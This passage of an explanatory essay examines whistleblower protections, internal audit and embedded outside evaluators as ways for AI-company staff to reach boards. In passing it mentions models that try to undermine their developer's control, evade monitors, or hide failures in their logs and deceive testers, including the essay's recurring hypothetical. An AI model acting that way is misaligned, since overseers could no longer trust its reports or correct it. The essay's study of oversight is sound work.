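An employee who qualifies has a strong position in court. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders have been unable to determine whether this was true of Aschenbrenner, but under SB 53 the company would have to prove it. However, the act's fines do not cover failure to run the anonymous process, so enforcing that requirement may depend on employees willing to sue.

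From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on what employees have disclosed to the state. The same office is already in court with OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It is not public whether any employee's report contributed to the suit.

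### European and federal law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff, as the European appendix to OpenAI's policy explains. It protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or when no one acted on an earlier report.

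The directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up reports, and OpenAI has given this job to Compliance. The directive does not require anyone to tell the board. It also does not apply in Britain, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have to rely on British whistleblowing law.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI safety. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked Sam Altman about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge whether federal intervention was necessary. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would ban retaliation against people who report certain AI dangers and violations to the government or inside their company. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it would not give employees a new route to directors.

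### Auditors who work for the board

Reporting channels depend on someone speaking up, but internal auditors can find problems that nobody has reported because they examine how a company manages its risks. They report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should adopt this practice from other industries.

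Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who help them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who take no part in the company's main operations and should be independent of senior management, so they can tell directors whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

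In the invented example, an auditor could choose one release in five at random and compare the original test reports with the directors' papers. The tester's model would have a 20% chance of being chosen, and an auditor who compared her memo with slide 41 would quickly see the problem. Knowing that someone might make this comparison should also discourage managers from writing "minor logging gaps".

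Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, as Schuett suggests. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff formally document safety objections and receive written answers, and that the objections go to people outside the management chain that wants the release. Auditors could enforce such a rule. Barkett and colleagues point out that before the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and those who overruled them also followed proper procedure. A written answer would at least show an auditor why an objection was overruled.

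Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow a company down and that senior managers can win them over. A chief executive who sets the head auditor's bonus could use it to do so. Auditors also have to recognise bad safety practices, and someone trained to check invoices may not know what a gap in a model's log could mean.

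### METR at Anthropic

Since October 2026, some companies have let outside safety researchers work in their offices. Anthropic has given six people from the evaluator METR laptops, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

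Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, within those limits, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. A tester could therefore tell METR about the log gaps without asking her manager. METR can publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

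Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the examiners home. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom than METR. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish.

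It is less clear whether METR can take a concern straight to Anthropic's directors. The directors can read METR's published reports, but these may appear months after a release and may leave out the details the directors most need.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire provide much less. The researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

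Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The tester's suspicion about the log gaps would interest them, but OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so a tester who hasn't been approved cannot use them to get around management.

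Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the passage containing these terms.

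Transluce has less time but a better route to the board. Its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests begins in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns that OpenAI's executives do not resolve directly to the committee.

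This channel bypasses management. If Transluce finds the log gaps while reviewing test records, directors will see its description of them before anyone at OpenAI can shorten it. The directors could not later say they hadn't been told, which matters for their oversight duty. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, although it does receive equipment and computing power from the company.

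METR's first assessment at OpenAI is about misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He thinks all four are good choices but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. These options may be enough for an assessor who wants to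 check a fact, but they won't help an employee who doesn't want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

Assessors also have limited time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A tester could have saved them a lot of time by telling them which 3 of 400 runs to look at.

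### Evidence that internal reporting helps

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) is probably the best-known study of such channels. Stubben and Welch obtained records of more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through systems run by NAVEX, the firm Anthropic now uses. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

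Stubben and Welch's finding is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but it does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. An honest, competent chief executive might encourage staff to report problems and also keep the company from being sued. If so, a new reporting line would do little for a company with a worse chief executive. Stubben and Welch adjusted for many differences between companies, but they could not directly measure how trustworthy managers were. A stronger test would introduce the same reporting system at different times in randomly chosen divisions of a company and compare the results.

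All the companies in the data had already bought a reporting system, so the study compares heavy use with light use, not companies with and without a system. Most reports to such systems concern personnel matters, such as harassment or unfair treatment. A system that handles these well may still mishandle a suspicion about a model, which few people in a compliance department could assess.

### Objections to bypass channels

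Directors don't have time to read every report. If staff send 75 reports a quarter and each takes 20 minutes, a director would need 25 hours to read them all, and perhaps only three would matter. Somebody has to screen them, but a screener who works for management would in effect be a fifth manager in the chain. A lawyer who works only for the board's safety committee would be a better choice. The committee could also require the full text of any report that a model had deceived its testers or that an executive had overruled a safety objection, and accept summaries of the rest.

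Every additional reader could leak confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited by NDTV. The fear is reasonable, since design details that are relevant to a model's risks can also be valuable to competitors. But it is a weaker reason not to tell directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. The tester could also describe what the model did to its log without explaining how the company built the model.

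Many directors would need expert help to understand her report, and asking the executives for that help would defeat the purpose of going around them. An assessor such as Transluce could examine the three runs and explain them to the committee within days.

Expert help would also help directors avoid relying on a one-sided report. Ilya Sutskever's memo reached the directors without going through Altman, and they acted on accusations that nobody had properly checked. A bypass channel should get a concern to directors before executives can stop it, but executives should still have a chance to respond before the board decides.

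Some channels may not work in practice. AIWI points out that a company's internal policy rarely gives employees rights they can enforce in court. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because if 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

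An Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that publishing a reporting policy matters much less than whether staff see reporting as a real option, and said that staff at Anthropic did. A board's safety committee could check this by asking an outside lawyer to submit a realistic but invented concern through the anonymous line, without telling management. The committee would then see how long the report took to arrive, who had read it on the way, and whether a warning such as "the model may be hiding its failures" was still in it.
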